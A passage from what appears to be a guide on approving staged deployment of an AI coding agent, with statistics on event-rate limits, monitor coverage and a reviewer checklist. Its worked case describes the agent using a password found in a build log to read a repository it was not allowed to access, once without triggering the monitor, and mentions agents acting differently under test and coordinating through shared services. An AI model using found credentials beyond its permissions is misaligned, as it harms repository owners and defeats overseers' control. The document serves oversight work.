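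Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing new systems on this principle, with safe operation at each scale supporting the move to the next. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies similar reasoning to airliners. A test programme of perhaps 1,000 flights cannot support a claim about the whole life of a type such as the Airbus A320 series, which had already made over 62 million flights. But at certification, the authority needs confidence only in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying. Safe operation in those months then supports a claim about the next six, when the fleet is larger.

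This works best when the product stays the same, but Fennmoor replaces its checkpoint every few days. After nine weeks, it would have excellent evidence about a model that nobody uses any more. It would have to either keep the whole company on an old checkpoint, which gives up much of the benefit of early use, or show that each new checkpoint is no worse, which needs a different kind of evidence.

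A quicker option is to reduce the harm an event can do. If every serious event damaged only a repository that an engineer could restore in an hour, repairing the damage from 60 events a day would take 60 hours, less than half a per cent of Fennmoor's engineering time. That would be annoying but probably acceptable. But even one event a week would be too many if it could expose a customer's data. Fennmoor could therefore let everyone use the agent on repositories that contain no secrets, on a network that holds only those repositories, and keep the stage 1 restrictions everywhere else.

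The company can also combine the trial with tests of its barriers. Suppose the agent attempted no forbidden actions in stage 1, so that attempts occur in at most 0.3 per cent of sessions. The 300 failed attempts by security staff suggest that at most 1 per cent of the agent's attempts would get past the gateway. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.003 per cent, or about four events a week at stage 2. If staff had made 1,260 attempts and all had failed, the limit would be one event a week, and Fennmoor would have reached its target with a combined 2,260 sessions and tests rather than 420,000 sessions. The two limits hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence, slightly less than before. The calculation also assumes that the staff tried the same routes an agent would.

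That assumption could easily be wrong, and even a small doubt about it greatly raises the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an engineer who is 90 per cent sure that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million, but sees a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong and the real figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possible error in the analysis. In Fennmoor's case, a 10 per cent chance that the agent can bypass the gateway completely would by itself allow six events a day.

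Fennmoor could also study tasks that nearly went wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each request in a set was to produce an unwanted answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Even requests the model usually refused had a small chance of producing one. The chance for the riskiest requests followed a regular pattern as the set grew, so the researchers could fit a line to the ten riskiest and extend it to larger sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings in their tests of the riskiest request, the forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time.

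The method suits short answers better than coding sessions, which can take hours and would be expensive to repeat. It also assumes that later requests come from the same mix as the tested ones. The method would probably give Fennmoor a useful warning if the agent were close to misbehaving on several tasks, but an approver should not use a low forecast as the main reason to begin stage 2.

### Why the sessions may not be independent

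The 3/n rule treats each session as an independent test, but many of Fennmoor's sessions will be alike. If each of the 25 users gave the agent essentially the same task 40 times, the trial would contain about 25 independent tests, and the upper limit would be about 11 per cent. The real upper limit is somewhere between 0.3 and 11 per cent, depending on how varied the tasks are.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. A change in driving conditions can make a self-driving car fail several times in a row, and one failure can leave a program in a damaged state that makes the next more likely. In some cases they studied, a clean record gave less confidence than a record with a few failures. A plausible explanation is that tests too similar to reveal much would also produce an unbroken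 run of successes. They also found that assuming the tests are independent sometimes does no harm, so the 3/n rule is a reasonable starting point as long as the approver asks how the sessions differed.

Clustering is more dangerous when many copies with the same flaws run at once. If a stage 2 session lasts an hour on average and people work an eight-hour day, about 2,500 copies will be running at any moment. Suppose a misleading comment in a popular file causes the agent to delete data, and staff need half an hour to notice and stop it. About 1,250 new sessions would start in that time, compared with about six in stage 1. The expected number of events does not show this risk, since it can be the same whether 1,000 events happen in one morning or over several years. Stage 2 therefore needs its own limits on how many copies can run at once and how many can start in an hour.

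The tasks will also change. Trained volunteers tend to choose work that suits the agent, whereas company-wide users will include people who have never supervised one. Everyone is likely to give the agent harder tasks as they come to trust it.

Monitors miss some events too. If Fennmoor's monitor catches 90 per cent of real events, as it did with the known cases, the upper limit rises only from 0.3 to 0.33 per cent. If it catches half, the limit doubles, to 120 events a day at stage 2. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months without an alert at the highest severity. Even 10 million such sessions would put the limit at three in 10 million, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor can recognise. OpenAI says the monitor caught every case that employees reported separately, which is a useful check but does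 not cover cases that employees failed to notice.

If the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, all 1,000 sessions could be misleading in the same way, and no formula can correct for that. Fennmoor can reduce the risk by giving the agent the same instructions in both stages, with no mention of a trial.

### A request for a new tool

On day 4, after 300 apparently clean sessions, the group asks for a tool that lets the agent install software packages. The group describes the tool as read-only because the agent would only download packages from Fennmoor's internal package server. A new tool changes the configuration, so the request goes to the approver.

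She asks a network engineer to trace a download. When the server does not have a package, it fetches it from the public internet, and every copy of the agent would use the same server. The tool would therefore give the agent an indirect route to the internet, and perhaps a place to leave files for other copies. The agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated through a similar shared service.

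The approver refuses the request as written but approves a narrower version, in which engineers copy a fixed set of packages onto the sealed network and each session gets its own read-only copy. The group must also wait until stage 1 ends, because adding the tool on day 5 would leave Fennmoor with 400 sessions without it and 600 with it. The upper limits for those two sets would be 0.75 and 0.5 per cent, instead of a single limit of 0.3 per cent for all 1,000 sessions.

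The group asks whether the earlier sessions can count towards the new configuration. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates such credit for self-driving cars. In its example, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old conditions replace about 120 in the new ones. But those new conditions contained fewer difficult situations, while a new tool gives an agent more ways to go wrong. The approver therefore gives no credit and requires another 1,000 sessions. This adds ten working days, which is a long wait for a tool that may be harmless, but the group can use the time to test it on the sealed network.

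### A serious event on day 6

On day 6, in the 560th session, a user asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent finds a password in an old build log and uses it to read a third repository, which is on the same server as the two it is allowed to use. The gateway does not block the connection because the server is on its list of allowed addresses. Security staff had not tested this route in their 300 attempts, which targeted only forbidden addresses.

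The monitor raises an alarm, and staff halt every copy because any of them might do the same. They cancel the password, keep the records and tell the third repository's owners that afternoon. The group's head wants to resume the next morning because the agent changed nothing, but the stop rules apply whether or not there was harm. When staff search the earlier records for the same password, they find that the agent also used it on day 3 without setting off an alarm, so the 300 sessions used to support the tool request included a violation.

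With one event in n sessions, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. For 560 sessions, the limit is 0.85 per cent with one event and 1.1 per cent with two, or about 170 and 225 events a day at stage 2. These formulas assume that the company fixed the number of sessions in advance, so they give a somewhat higher limit than necessary for a trial that an event has cut short.

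Even one event in a full 1,000 sessions would have put the limit at 0.47 per cent, or 95 events a day. To reach its target of one event a week, Fennmoor would then have needed about 660,000 sessions with no second event, which would take 33 days at stage 2 volume. Salako and Zhao similarly found that each additional failure requires significantly more testing.

The group proposes to remove passwords from the build logs. The agent could then no longer find them there, but it might still use a password it found elsewhere. Before deciding, the approver has staff plant harmless fake passwords in 300 sessions on a sealed network, and the agent tries them in 21, or 7 per cent. If one stage 2 session in a hundred contained a stray password, the agent would use about 14 a day. The approver allows a new stage 1, with the permitted repositories on a server of their own, but rules out stage 2 for this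 checkpoint. The group can fairly complain that this is a severe restriction for an event that hurt nobody, but its engineers can still use the last released model, and the test with planted passwords showed that the event was not a one-off.

The new stage 1 starts its count at zero, but the first attempt stays on the record. Otherwise, a company could restart after every event and report only the run that happened to be clean. An agent with a true event rate of 0.3 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 sessions without an event. In ten attempts, it has about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

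### A checklist for the reviewer

A company could fill in every field of this permit without changing how its staff use the model. A reviewer with access to the records could check for this as follows.

1. Ask for applications that the approver refused or narrowed. If there are none, read the riskiest one that went through and look for the questions the approver asked.
2. Pick a session at random and compare its weights, instructions, tools and safeguards with the permit.
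3. Find the results that would have ended the trial, and confirm that someone wrote them down before the first session.
4. Have someone try to break a limit from inside the agent's environment. Include forbidden material on permitted servers.
5. Test any claim of zero events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. For an agent, find out how many planted cases the monitor caught and how many sessions used this exact configuration.
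6. Count the different users and kinds of task. A thousand sessions on ten tasks deserve much less weight than a thousand on five hundred.
7. Multiply the upper limit on the event rate by the volume of the next stage. Ask a senior manager to accept that number of events in writing, or to name the other evidence that makes it unlikely.
8. Time a full stop, and work out how many sessions would start before it took effect.
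9. Look for abandoned trials of the same checkpoint, since the clean run in the application may have been the fifth attempt.
10. Read the notes from a recent review of the trial. The FAA's guide for flight-test debriefings includes the question "What events prompted questions that were never adequately answered?" After several hundred sessions with a new model, an empty answer probably means that nobody asked.
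11. Search for sessions that ran after the permit expired, and for renewals that repeat the old application word for word.
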